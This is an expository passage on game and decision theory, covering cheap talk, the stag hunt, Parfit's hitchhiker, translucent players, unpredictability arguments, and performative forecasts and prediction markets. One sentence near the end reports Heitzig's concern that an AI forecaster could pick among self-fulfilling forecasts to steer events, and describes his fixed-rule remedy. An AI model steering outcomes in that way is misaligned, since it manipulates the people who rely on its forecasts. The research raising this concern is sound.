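In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Susan and Roberto work in the same building and want to have dinner together. Their town has three good restaurants and a poor one by the station. Eating together is worth 3 to each of them at a good restaurant and 1 at the poor one, while eating alone is worth zero or less. As they get into their separate cars, Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2."

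Roberto has good reason to believe her. If Susan thinks he believes her, she expects to find him at Eatery 2 and so wants to go there herself. Farrell and Rabin call a declaration like this "self-committing", because the speaker wants to carry it out if the listener believes it. It is also "self-signalling", meaning that Susan wants Roberto to believe it only if it is true, since she would eat alone if she sent him to Eatery 2 and went somewhere else.

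Even so, Roberto might ignore her. If he always ignores what she says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if her words are random, he is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a "babbling" equilibrium, and it exists in every game of cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd in this case, because Susan and Roberto share a language and she has no reason to lie. They think people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

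A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. Suppose Susan and Roberto run a joint project. They get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan promises to work hard. Whatever Roberto does, she gets 1 more by slacking, so she will not want to keep her promise even if he believes it. She would also like him to work hard whether or not she intends to work hard herself. Roberto has no reason to work hard, even if he trusts her.

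In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, Aumann (1990) presented a harder case, which Farrell and Rabin retell as a story about two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Each must decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

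Artemis says that she will hunt stag. This is self-committing, because if Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by doing the same and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But it is not self-signalling. Even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, since this leaves more rabbits for her and raises her payoff from 7 to 8. Artemis would therefore say the same thing whatever she planned, and Aumann concluded that even an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". Calliope gets nothing if she hunts stag alone. If q is the probability that Artemis will hunt stag, Calliope expects 9q from hunting stag and 8q + 7(1 − q) from hunting rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if q is above 7/8.

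Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talking would help the hunters a lot. Farrell had earlier suggested that it matters whether the speaker chooses the message or the act first. A hunter who speaks before making up her mind may decide on stag because she expects the other to believe her. If she has already chosen rabbits, she has every reason to lie.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona, using three versions of the game, one of them with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. In each round, one player sent an anonymous partner a written message saying which option they intended to play, and then both chose. When the message promised the equivalent of hunting stag, both players did so 89.5% of the time, compared with 13% to 21% without messages across the three versions. When senders had to choose before writing the message, they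 behaved more as Aumann would expect. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept only about one in ten of those promises, so reluctance to break a written promise does not explain why the messages worked in the other games.

An experiment in which both players sent messages gave Aumann more support. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self Enforcing* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 2001) found that agreements are fragile when players care what the other does even if they mean to play safe themselves. According to Charness, when both players had announced the better option, they chose it only 50% of the time. The figure was 96% in a similar game where the safe option paid the same whatever the other player did. In that game, nobody planning to play safe had a reason to lie. The two experiments differed in several ways, and it is hard to say why talk worked so much better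 in Barcelona. In both, however, players took the better option more often when they could talk, so Aumann's argument does not show that listeners should ignore every declaration that is not self-signalling.

### The two gates case with a guard who only listens

Suppose the guard in the two gates case cannot read intentions, can rely only on what the traveller says, and wants to keep the traveller's gain as small as possible. "I'm leaving by the West gate" then fails both tests. If the guard believes it and goes West, the traveller does better to use the East gate. And the traveller wants the guard to believe it only if it is false.

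If the guard believed everything, the traveller could say "West", leave by the East gate and collect 100. A guard who took every statement for a lie would do no better, because the traveller could say "East" and go East. The traveller can also exploit partial trust. If the guard goes to the named gate 70% of the time, a traveller who says "West" and leaves by the East gate can expect to collect 70 on average.

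Suppose instead that the guard ignores the words and stands at the East gate with probability q. Leaving by East is then worth 100(1 − q), and leaving by West is worth 80q. The traveller will take whichever is better, so the guard does best to make them equal:

100(1 − q) = 80q, so q = 5/9

Either gate is then worth 80 × 5/9, or about 44.4, to the traveller. The guard cannot do better by listening. If the guard's chance of being at East depended on which of the two messages the traveller sent, it would differ from 5/9 after at least one of them. The traveller could then expect more than 44.4 by sending that message and going East if the chance were lower than 5/9, or West if it were higher.

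The traveller has to be unpredictable too. Suppose the traveller leaves by East with probability p. The traveller expects 80(1 − p) if the guard is at East and 100p if the guard is at West. These are equal when p = 4/9, and the traveller then expects 44.4 wherever the guard stands. The traveller uses East, the better gate, slightly less than half the time because the guard is there more often.

This is much better than the traveller did by following through on an intention the guard could read, which was worth at most 10. EDT and CDT also agree here, because once the traveller has spoken, the choice of gate neither affects where the guard is standing nor gives evidence about it.

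*Deceived while Rational* (Crawford 2019) describes two cases much like this one. Before D-Day, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais. The Germans concentrated their defences at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. In the other case, from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the pursuer sends the message, and it is true. The defeated general Cao Cao can escape by an easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, lights campfires along Huarong Road and waits there in ambush. Cao Cao thinks the fires are a trick, chooses Huarong Road and runs into the ambush.

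Crawford points out that in any equilibrium of games like these, the message carries no information and the listener ignores it. Yet in both stories the listener responds to the message and loses. Both winners would also have preferred to win at the other location, the Allies at an undefended Calais and Kongming on the main road.

In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) had already explained how lies like the one before D-Day can succeed. Rational speakers can gain by deceiving listeners who are not fully rational, even though rational listeners are not fooled. In the two gates case, we can calculate how many trusting listeners this requires. Suppose 60% of guards simply go to whichever gate the traveller names. By saying "West" and leaving by East, the traveller expects at least 60, even if every other guard sees through the lie. Now suppose only 20% of guards are trusting, and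 the others know this. After hearing "West", the others can stand at East 69% of the time instead of 56%, which brings the overall chance of a guard at East back to 5/9, so the traveller gains nothing by lying. With these payoffs, lying helps the traveller only if more than 4/9 of guards are trusting. This simple version does not explain why the winners in Crawford's stories took the smaller prize, because the traveller's best lie here wins the better gate.

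### Parfit's hitchhiker

A listener who can detect lies can learn from what a speaker says he intends. One such listener is the driver whom Parfit's hitchhiker promises to pay on arrival. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) quotes the original 1984 story, in which the hitchhiker cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away.

Greene points out that the story also requires a hitchhiker who cares only about getting home and keeping his money, not about honesty or gratitude. He must have no way to bind himself to pay, and the driver must have no way to punish him if he refuses. Under these conditions, "I will pay you when we arrive" fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests for a hitchhiker who follows CDT or EDT. Once the driver has believed him and taken him home, he has nothing to gain by paying, and he would want her to believe him whether or not he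 meant it. A driver with only his words to go on would leave him stranded.

Let rescue be worth $1,000,000 and let the payment be $1,000. Suppose the driver judges correctly 90% of the time whether a hitchhiker will pay, and rescues only those she expects to pay. Then

Value of being someone who pays = 0.9 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $899,100

Value of being someone who doesn't = 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

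If the driver's accuracy is a, hitchhikers who pay do better when a × 999,000 is greater than (1 − a) × 1,000,000, which is true when a is above 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. The threshold in Newcomb's problem was slightly higher, at 50.05%, because a one-boxer always gives up the $1,000, whereas the hitchhiker pays only if the driver rescues him.

These calculations assume that the driver acts on her judgement, which may not be sensible. Suppose only one hitchhiker in a hundred would pay. At 90% accuracy, she correctly trusts 0.9% of all hitchhikers and wrongly trusts 9.9%, so only one in twelve of those she trusts will pay, and a lift earns her about $83 on average. If a lift costs her more than that in time and fuel, she should leave everyone in the desert, including the few who would pay.

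A hitchhiker who follows CDT or EDT refuses to pay once he reaches town, because he knows he has already been rescued. He can predict this while still in the desert, so he cannot sincerely promise to pay, and he can expect only $100,000. An updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying on arrival had an expected value of $899,100 in advance. The question of whether it makes sense to follow such a policy after getting what it was meant to secure applies to updateless theories in general.

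Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is equivalent to leaving the $1,000 behind in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. In each case a predictor provides something worth $1,000,000 only if she expects the agent to give up $1,000 after receiving it. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the image of dying in the desert, or the thought of betraying someone who saved their life, may sway people. They put little faith in intuitions that depend so much on how one tells the story. This undermines the intuition for paying as much as the intuition for taking both boxes. Greene's conditions also rule out gratitude as a reason to pay.

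Philosophers have disagreed about what a driver like this needs to detect. According to Greene, Parfit's driver detects beliefs, while Gauthier wrote about people who can see one another's dispositions. In a similar story by John Broome, a wolf who can read a shepherd's intentions will let a flock pass only if the shepherd means to hand over the best lamb afterwards. Greene argues that what matters in all these cases is whether someone can reliably predict what the agent will do. A driver who thinks an honest hitchhiker will change his mind in town has no reason to stop for him.

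The table compares a driver who detects lies with one who predicts payment, each with 90% accuracy. The difference matters when a hitchhiker promises sincerely and then changes his mind.

| Hitchhiker | Driver detects lies | Driver predicts payment |
|---|---|---|
| Promises sincerely and pays | $899,100 | $899,100 |
| Promises sincerely, then changes his mind | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Lies | $100,000 | $100,000 |

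If the driver detects lies, the hitchhiker who does best is one who sincerely promises to pay and changes his mind after the ride. He cannot plan to do this, because his promise would then be a lie. Kavka's agent could not plan to take the million and leave the toxin for the same reason. If the driver instead predicts whether the hitchhiker will pay, he cannot get a free ride even by luck. Greene notes that people usually care about what others will do, and seldom about their intentions alone, so drivers who predict payment are more realistic.

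According to Greene, such predictions are common in everyday life, as when a parole board or an employer decides whom to trust. Sometimes people make these predictions about themselves. Imagine you usually run four laps of a park but cannot face that today, so you promise yourself that you will stop after three. The promise will get you to go running only if you believe it. If you expect to talk yourself into a fourth lap once you are running, you may stay at home.

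### People who are partly readable

Parfit's hitchhiker always reveals his intentions, but real people are harder to read. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier began with transparent people, who are directly aware of one another's dispositions, and then turned to "translucent" people, who can judge one another's dispositions better than by guesswork but not with certainty. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers*, people do best by becoming disposed to behave morally towards others with the same disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* remarks that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

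*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) brings this idea into game theory with the example of two firms that can each sue the other. Suing earns a firm a small reward r and costs the other firm a large penalty p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each firm does better by suing, whatever its rival does. But each firm must first discuss the decision with its board, and the news may leak. Suppose a firm believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε, and that its rival will sue if and only if it hears of the plan. The expected value of suing is then r − εp and that of holding back is zero, so the firm holds back if εp is greater than r. With a reward of $1 million and a penalty of $20 million, it holds back if the chance of a leak is above 5%.

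In standard game theory, a player compares options while assuming that the others will do the same thing whichever one the player chooses. Halpern and Pass instead let each player have beliefs about what the others would do if that player switched options. They considered modelling the leaks and responses directly, but the responses might leak too, and so might the responses to those. It would also be unclear what it means for a firm to intend an act that it would revise after learning its rival's plans.

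Their approach assumes that any switch might be discovered. But suppose a firm can tell its board it won't sue, then sue at the last moment, too late for a leak. A firm that followed CDT would do this, and a rival who knew that would not be reassured by news of the firm's peaceful intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same worry about transparent players, asking why anyone should expect them to carry out a visible intention if they would benefit from ignoring it.

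Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, used the idea to explain why people cooperate with strangers in experiments. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player can pay a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. Consider a player who intends to cooperate and thinks that the other will cooperate with probability β. The player also thinks that the other would notice a change of plan with probability α, and would then defect. Cooperating is worth βb − c, and switching to defection is worth (1 − α)βb. The player therefore does better to cooperate when

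αβb > c

For example, if a player can give a benefit of 10 at a cost of 2, and thinks the other player is 80% likely to cooperate, then cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of detection is above 25%. The formula fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger and less when the cost is higher. But this is weak evidence for translucency, because people who cooperated out of concern for others would probably respond in the same way.

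The players in these experiments are usually anonymous and linked only by computer, so they can't reveal their intentions through their faces or voices. Capraro and Halpern reply that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where those beliefs may be wrong. They cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies, and others in which people gave more to a common fund after seeing pictures of watching eyes. Their model requires only that a player believe the other can detect their intentions, even if the belief is false. Players who realised that nobody could detect their intentions would set α at zero, and in the model they would then have no reason to cooperate.

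## When every forecast of a choice makes itself false

A translucent player partly reveals its intentions to a predictor. An agent can also learn what the predictor expects and take it into account. Some agents respond to forecasts of their choice in ways that make every such forecast false.

### Four ways to respond to a forecast

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) imagines a predictor who must tell him whether he will turn his head left or right. With two possible forecasts and two possible acts, his act can depend on the forecast in only four ways.

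| Rule | Told "left" | Told "right" | True forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | Turns left | Turns left | "Left" |
| Always right | Turns right | Turns right | "Right" |
| Copy | Turns left | Turns right | Both |
| Reverse | Turns right | Turns left | Neither |

Only reversal makes every forecast false. If Scriven copies, whichever forecast is made comes true, so the predictor cannot be wrong and in effect chooses which way he turns. With more than two options, reversing means responding to each forecast with an act other than the one forecast. With three options, 8 of the 27 possible rules for responding to a forecast do this.

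Reversal doesn't require any special kind of freedom. Scriven points out that it would be simple to program a computer to do it. The general recipe, known as a diagonal construction, has three steps:

1. List every forecast the predictor could make.
2. For each forecast, pick an act that would make it false.
3. Build an agent who finds out the forecast and then does the act picked for it.

The name makes sense when there are many predictors, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each has its own agent, who learns its forecast and does the opposite. In a table with a row for each predictor and a column for each agent, the forecasts that are certain to fail lie on the diagonal, where each predictor forecasts its own agent's choice. Svozil's *Forecast and event control* connects agents who defy forecasts with Cantor's diagonal proof that no list can contain all the real numbers, and with Turing's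 work on the halting problem.

The halting problem is to find a program that can determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, we could write another program, D, that takes the text of a program as its input and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, either answer from H is wrong, so H cannot exist.

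D can do the opposite of what H predicts because it contains a copy of H, whereas Scriven's head-turner has to hear the forecast. For every supposed H, the proof produces a program that H gets wrong, but another program could still get it right. D either stops or runs forever, so either a program that always outputs "stops" or one that always outputs "runs forever" is right about D.

### Defied forecasts, blocked plans and violated norms

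When an agent defies a forecast, the forecast is false and the agent succeeds. In the two gates case, a traveller who follows through on an intention usually meets the guard, so the forecast is true and the traveller fails. The guard could be right every time without paradox.

It is easy to confuse making a forecast false with blocking a plan. Svozil describes an experimenter who has total control over some event and prevents it whenever an agent predicts it or tries to bring it about. The experimenter makes a forecast false if the agent only predicts the event, but blocks a plan, as the guard does, if the agent is trying to bring it about.

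The two gates case would become a case of defiance if the traveller could see the guard before choosing a gate. The traveller would use whichever gate was unguarded, so the guard could never be at the gate the traveller chose. A guard who wanted to limit the damage would stay at the East gate and let the traveller leave by the West gate with 80.

A choice can also defeat itself by violating the norm the agent followed in making it, even if nobody forecasts or blocks anything. Suppose someone lets you take or leave $10 and will also give you $1,000 if your choice is irrational. Leaving the $10 looks irrational, so it seems to earn the $1,000. But if it does, leaving the $10 is the best way to make money, so it is rational and earns nothing. The philosopher Haim Gaifman devised paradoxes of this kind.

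### Can a forecast fail if nobody announces it?

A predictor can reveal a forecast without announcing it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another accident, drives more carefully and doesn't have one.

Scriven then considers a predictor who reveals nothing. He calls an agent "contrapredictive" if surprising the predictor is worth more to the agent than any difference between the options. Such an agent could choose between two options by tossing a coin, and the predictor would be right only half the time. But an agent who knows everything the predictor knows can do better by working out the forecast and then doing something else. If a surprise is worth $100, tossing a coin earns $50 on average, while acting against the forecast earns $100. With ten options, choosing at random earns $90 on average,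 so working out the forecast adds only $10.

Scriven's proof that nobody can rationally predict this agent runs as follows:

1. Suppose the predictor's information supports a definite forecast, and the forecast is true.
2. The agent has the same information and enough time to reason from it, so the agent works out the forecast.
3. The agent wants to make the forecast false, so the agent does something else.
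4. The forecast is therefore false, which contradicts the first step.

So either the predictor's information supports no forecast, or some of that information is false. Keeping the forecast secret does not help, because the predictor has no sound forecast to keep secret. In Scriven's words, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He does not conclude that the agent's choice has no cause. Someone could explain the choice afterwards, even though nobody could have inferred it beforehand.

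A second predictor who watched the first might hope to forecast the reversal. Scriven replies that an agent who knows what the second predictor knows can work out that forecast too. But if one predictor forecasts "left" and the other "right", the agent cannot make both forecasts false.

David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied to Scriven in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They first point out that the predictor can't succeed by making a forecast and then reversing it. However many times the predictor changes the forecast, the agent duplicates the final version and acts against it.

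Lewis and Richardson's own objection is to Scriven's assumption that the predictor and the agent can both have enough time to finish their calculations. They call this the "Compatibility Premise" and see no reason to believe it, given how much each side has to calculate. The predictor has to work out what the agent will do, which includes how the agent will try to duplicate the forecast. The agent has to work out the forecast, which includes the predictor's calculation about the agent.

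For example, suppose each side needs one second more than the other has. If the agent has 10 seconds, the predictor needs 11, but the agent then needs 12, so no pair of times is enough for both. If the predictor finishes and the agent does not, the forecast is true. If the predictor cannot finish, it has to guess, which shows only that this predictor was too slow for this agent.

Lewis and Richardson think that ordinary language makes the premise look harmless. For any agent, there could be a predictor with enough time to finish, and for any predictor, there could be an agent with enough time. It doesn't follow that both could finish in the same contest, though saying "both can do enough" suggests that they could. Scriven needs such a contest to show that a single agent would defeat every possible predictor. Without it, his argument shows only that for each predictor there is some agent it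 would fail against, much as there is a different D for each H in Turing's proof.

Scriven could instead imagine an agent with unlimited time, who always waits until the calculation is complete. But then the predictor could also have unlimited time. If both eventually finished, the Compatibility Premise would be true after all. Otherwise both would calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson deny is possible even in principle.

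Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, gives a reason to think that a predictor needs only a small advantage. There is a program that can simulate any program taking n² steps in only about n^2.0001 steps, where n is the length of the input. So Alice can predict Bob if she has slightly more computing power than he does and can get the information she needs about him. Aaronson thinks getting this information is the more serious obstacle.

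Lewis and Richardson's objection refutes the claim that some people are unpredictable in principle. It doesn't help a predictor whose reasoning the agent can copy in time. It also doesn't help one who announces the forecast, because the agent can then do the opposite without calculating anything.

### Sealed forecasts

Aaronson suggests that Alice could put her forecast in a sealed envelope, which Bob opens only after he has acted. Or she could send him an encrypted forecast beforehand and the key afterwards, using a method that prevents her from changing the forecast in between. She could then prove that she had known what he would do.

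Sealing the forecast works because an agent cannot copy or reverse a forecast they have not seen. Of the four rules in the table, only "always left" and "always right" remain, and each has exactly one true forecast. An agent who wants to reverse the forecast still has to turn left or right, and a good enough predictor can predict which. But if the agent tosses a coin, the forecast in the envelope will be right only half the time.

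The envelope doesn't help if the agent can work out what is inside, as Scriven's agent does. It also fails if the predictor acts on the forecast in view of the agent, as the insurer did. The guard's post in the two gates case is in effect a sealed forecast, because the traveller cannot see it in time. The opaque box in Newcomb's problem also hides the forecast, and making both boxes transparent lets the agent defy it.

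Some writers find it reassuring that nobody could tell us our choices in advance without giving us the chance to choose differently. Aaronson is not reassured, because he thinks that if the forecasts in Alice's envelopes were reliably correct, Bob's view of himself would probably change as much as if he had known them beforehand.

### Public forecasts that come true

Economic forecasts and election polls cannot be kept secret, because their purpose is to inform people. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, answered him in 1954 by proving that a public forecast can account for its own effects and still come true, as long as people's response to it is continuous (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative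 Prediction*, 2023).

Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast x of a candidate's share of the vote, where 0 means no votes and 1 means all of them. Let R(x) be the share she then receives. The forecast comes true if

R(x) = x

A forecast x that comes true is a fixed point of R, meaning that R(x) = x. Her share cannot be below 0 or above 1, so R(x) − x is at least zero when x = 0 and at most zero when x = 1. If R has no jumps, R(x) − x must therefore equal zero for some x from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

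For example, suppose 60% of voters tell the pollster that they intend to vote for the candidate, and they all mean it. Some of them want her to do respectably but don't want her to win, so they will switch if she looks too strong. Her share after a forecast of x is

R(x) = 0.7 − 0.4x

If the pollster publishes the 60% figure, the candidate gets 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.46, or 46%, and loses a two-way race. The poll measured voters' intentions accurately, but publishing it changed them. A published forecast x comes true if x = 0.7 − 0.4x, which gives x = 0.5, so a forecast of 50% would be correct.

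A pollster who did not know the formula could find this forecast by trial and error, if voters revised their intentions after each poll. Publishing 46% would raise her support to 51.6%, and publishing that would lower it to 49.4%. Each poll would be 0.4 times as far from 50% as the one before. If each extra point in the forecast lowered her support by more than a point, the polls would move further from 50%, although a fixed point would still exist.

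Scriven doubts that the theorem tells us much about agents who want to defy forecasts. Simon's pollster knows how people would have voted without a forecast and how they respond to one, but the voters don't. A voter who found out both facts could work out an exact forecast of the result and spoil it. With a single voter, the candidate's share can only be 0 or 1, so if that voter always does the opposite of what is forecast, no forecast can come true. In a large electorate, one defiant voter could upset a forecast of the exact count but would hardly affect a forecast to the nearest percentage point.

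The theorem also fails if the response jumps. Scriven imagines supporters who desert a candidate as soon as a forecast shows her winning. Suppose she gets 55% of the vote after any forecast of 50% or less, and 45% after any higher forecast. Then any forecast of 50% or less is too low and any higher forecast is too high, so no forecast comes true. Scriven finds such a jump plausible because the predicted winner changes at 50%. But the jump has to be big enough. If only 3% of the electorate deserted her, she would get 52% after any forecast above 50%, and a forecast of 52% would come true.

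Continuity also matters for a single agent. Scriven claims that someone who wants to be unpredictable can falsify forecasts of percentages as easily as forecasts of single acts. If the predictor says that the agent will turn left r% of the time, the agent can turn left (100 − r)% of the time. But this response varies continuously with the forecast, and a forecast of 50% comes true. To falsify every forecast, the agent needs a response with a jump, such as always turning left if the forecast is 50% or less and never turning left if it is higher.

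Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by making a conditional forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. Policy makers impose social distancing if a forecaster puts the probability of many infections above one half. There will be few infections with distancing and many without it, so a high forecast brings the probability down to zero and a low one raises it to one. But the forecaster can still truthfully say what will happen with distancing and what will happen without it. This conditional forecast stays true whatever policy makers do, because it affects infections only through their decision. However, it does not say how many infections to expect. Similarly, Scriven will turn right if he hears "left", but saying so does not forecast which way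 he will turn.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a further limit to the theorem. Even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

Several different forecasts can also each come true, as with the agent who copies. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will hear the answer too, and a confident answer will bring in money and effort. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be correct if it were the one given, so whoever picks the forecast helps to decide the company's future. Heitzig is concerned that an AI system could use this freedom to steer events, and proposes that it report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule. Whichever part of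 the set people act on, the resulting probability must also be in the set. Such a set always exists, even if no single forecast would be correct, but a wide set may give the founder little information.

### Prices that might defeat themselves

In prediction markets, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a certain event happens, and people read the price as the event's probability. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that a price can make itself wrong when one side looks sure to win, because that side's supporters may become complacent while the other side's supporters become alarmed and turn out in greater numbers.

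Nechepurenko calls a price self-defeating if raising it makes the outcome less likely. This is a weaker condition than having no true forecast. In the poll example, a higher forecast always reduces the candidate's votes, but a forecast of 50% still comes true.

The suggested cases are the Brexit referendum, when the markets gave Remain a chance of about 75% on the day, and the 2016 US presidential election, when forecasts in October gave Hillary Clinton 84% to 90%. Both favourites lost. Nechepurenko does not treat this as proof, because nobody can observe how the votes would have gone if the forecasts had been secret. Without that comparison, nobody can separate an ordinary forecasting error from an effect of the forecast, or tell whether complacency outweighed any bandwagon effect. Events with a 75% chance also fail to happen a quarter of the time, and these two cases attract attention because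 the favourites lost. Another reason for caution is that, on Nechepurenko's own account, donors, journalists and politicians respond to market prices far more than ordinary voters do, but complacency would have to affect voters to change the turnout.

Markets about one person's plans are closer to the puzzles, because the person can see the forecast and has considerable control over whether it comes true. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own future, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. The events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events.

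This gap could arise if high prices made people complacent, or equally if traders were too optimistic about other people's goals. The data do not suggest widespread defiance. If most people had reversed the forecasts, high prices would have gone with failure. Instead, among people with at least three earlier markets of this kind, those with the best records had an average price of 54% and succeeded 50% of the time, while those with the worst records had an average price of about 42% and succeeded 38% of the time. Prices could still have a weaker effect on effort, in either direction. Chen and colleagues leave open whether optimistic prices help or hurt. Researchers could test this by showing the price to some people, chosen at random, and hiding it from the others.

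## Whether a deliberating agent can use a forecast of its own choice

People who open a prediction market on their own plans can watch the price, a forecast of what they will do, while they decide. Some philosophers think that an agent who is still deciding should not use such a forecast, however accurate it is. They argue this partly from puzzles in which an agent who uses the forecast keeps switching between options.

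### Choices that cancel their own reasons

Gaifman (1999) describes two such puzzles in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*. In the Irrational Man, Mr Z offers Adam two boxes with $10 in each. Adam can take just the left-hand box or both. Z adds that he will pay a $100 bonus if Adam chooses irrationally, that is, if he takes one option while believing the other would bring him more. Adam trusts Z completely and knows that Z reasons perfectly.

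Without the bonus, Adam should take both boxes. Taking only one looks irrational, so it seems to be worth $110. But as in the simpler puzzle about taking or leaving $10, taking one box to get the bonus makes that choice rational, and he gets only $10. Taking both boxes now looks irrational, so it seems to be worth $120. But if he takes both for that reason, this choice is rational too, and he gets no bonus.

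Adam might conclude that he can't win the bonus and settle for $20. But if taking both boxes is the only rational choice, taking one must be irrational, and the bonus seems to be available again. Tossing a coin doesn't help. If tossing is rational, it earns no bonus, and Adam would do better to take both boxes. Gaifman's solution is for Adam to take both boxes and leave the bonus out of his deliberation. The offer still makes sense to everyone else. Adam cannot take one box in order to get the bonus, but if he takes one on a whim, believing that two would be better, Z will pay him $100, probably to his surprise.

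The other puzzle is about advice. Clive asks Eve for a loan of $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 interest. Cassandra, who is good at predicting what people will do, warns Eve that Clive will probably break his promise. She also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway, and Eve hears about this prediction.

| | Clive repays with interest | Clive repays without interest | Clive never repays |
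|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Eve | 13 | 7 | −16 |
| Eve's original probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cassandra's probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Refusing is worth 0. Before she met Cassandra, Eve put the value of lending at 8.9. She now averages the two sets of probabilities, giving Cassandra's a weight of 0.8 because of her good record. This makes the value of lending

0.30 × 13 + 0.28 × 7 − 0.42 × 16 = −0.86

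so Eve should refuse. But refusing would make Cassandra's prediction about Eve false and spoil her record. Suppose her weight then falls to 0.7. The value of lending becomes

0.35 × 13 + 0.27 × 7 − 0.38 × 16 = 0.36

so Eve should lend. Lending would make the prediction true and push Cassandra's weight above 0.8, in which case Eve should refuse. Whatever Eve does, the other choice will look better as soon as she has done it. With these numbers the answer changes at a weight of about 0.73, so the loop arises only if a single failed prediction takes Cassandra below that.

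The same problem arises even if Eve doesn't calculate expected values. Suppose she follows the advice of anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time over five or more predictions, and otherwise follows her own inclination, which is to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses, the record becomes seven out of nine, or 78%, and by her own rule she should have followed her inclination and lent. If she lends, it becomes eight out of nine, or 89%, and she should have followed Cassandra's advice and refused.

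Both puzzles have a self-confirming version. In the Rational Man, Z pays the $100 bonus for choosing rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it. Yet the bonus gives him no extra reason to take both boxes. If the second box were locked, paying a locksmith $11 to get the $10 inside would be irrational and would lose him the bonus. Cassandra's counterpart is Jonah, who gives advice and adds, "I know you'll take it." Taking the advice improves Jonah's record, which seems to give a further reason for taking it. Nobody contradicts themselves in these cases, but the agent still counts a choice as a reason for making it.

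### Leaving the choosing out of the reasons

Under Gaifman's acyclicity principle, an agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to any of the options, but not to the agent's own choosing among them. Eve may therefore use Cassandra's opinion of Clive, but not the thought that refusing would prove Cassandra wrong about Eve. The weight stays at 0.8, so Eve refuses, and the failed prediction goes on Cassandra's record afterwards.

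Gaifman says that Eve then has no rational ground for regret. But if Clive came back the next day with the same request, Eve would have to use the new record, give Cassandra a weight of 0.7, and lend him the money. A friend who had watched her refuse would already think lending was the better choice. Eve avoids the loop by ignoring evidence while she decides and accepting it right afterward.

The principle has an exemption for signalling. Someone may meet a friend at the airport to show affection, even when it would be just as easy to meet in town. Their reason refers to their own choice, but only as something for the friend to notice. Signals can also be deceptive. If Z were fallible and had kept his bonus secret, but Adam had heard about it from someone else, Adam could rationally take one box to make Z think he was being irrational.

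Gaifman uses the principle to explain why people cannot try to have an intention just for the sake of having it. If Z offers you $100 to raise your arm, you have a reason to raise it. If he instead offers $100 for choosing to raise it, you can signal that choice by raising your arm in a way that convinces him you meant to. But if Z has a device that detects your real attitude, he is asking you to make the choice for the sake of having made it. Gaifman thinks this is incoherent, because people can bring about what they choose but not their reasons for choosing it.

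Z's device does the same job as the scanner in the toxin puzzle. Kavka thought the million was hard to win because the agent has no reason to drink, but Gaifman's point also applies when the act is harmless. It doesn't rule out the indirect methods that Kavka's contract forbids, such as a side bet, because these give the agent an ordinary reason to act. Gaifman also allows for levels of choice, in which a person uses one standard to choose another for everyday decisions. Gauthier's agent, who adopts a way of deliberating because it is beneficial, might be doing this.

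### The betting argument

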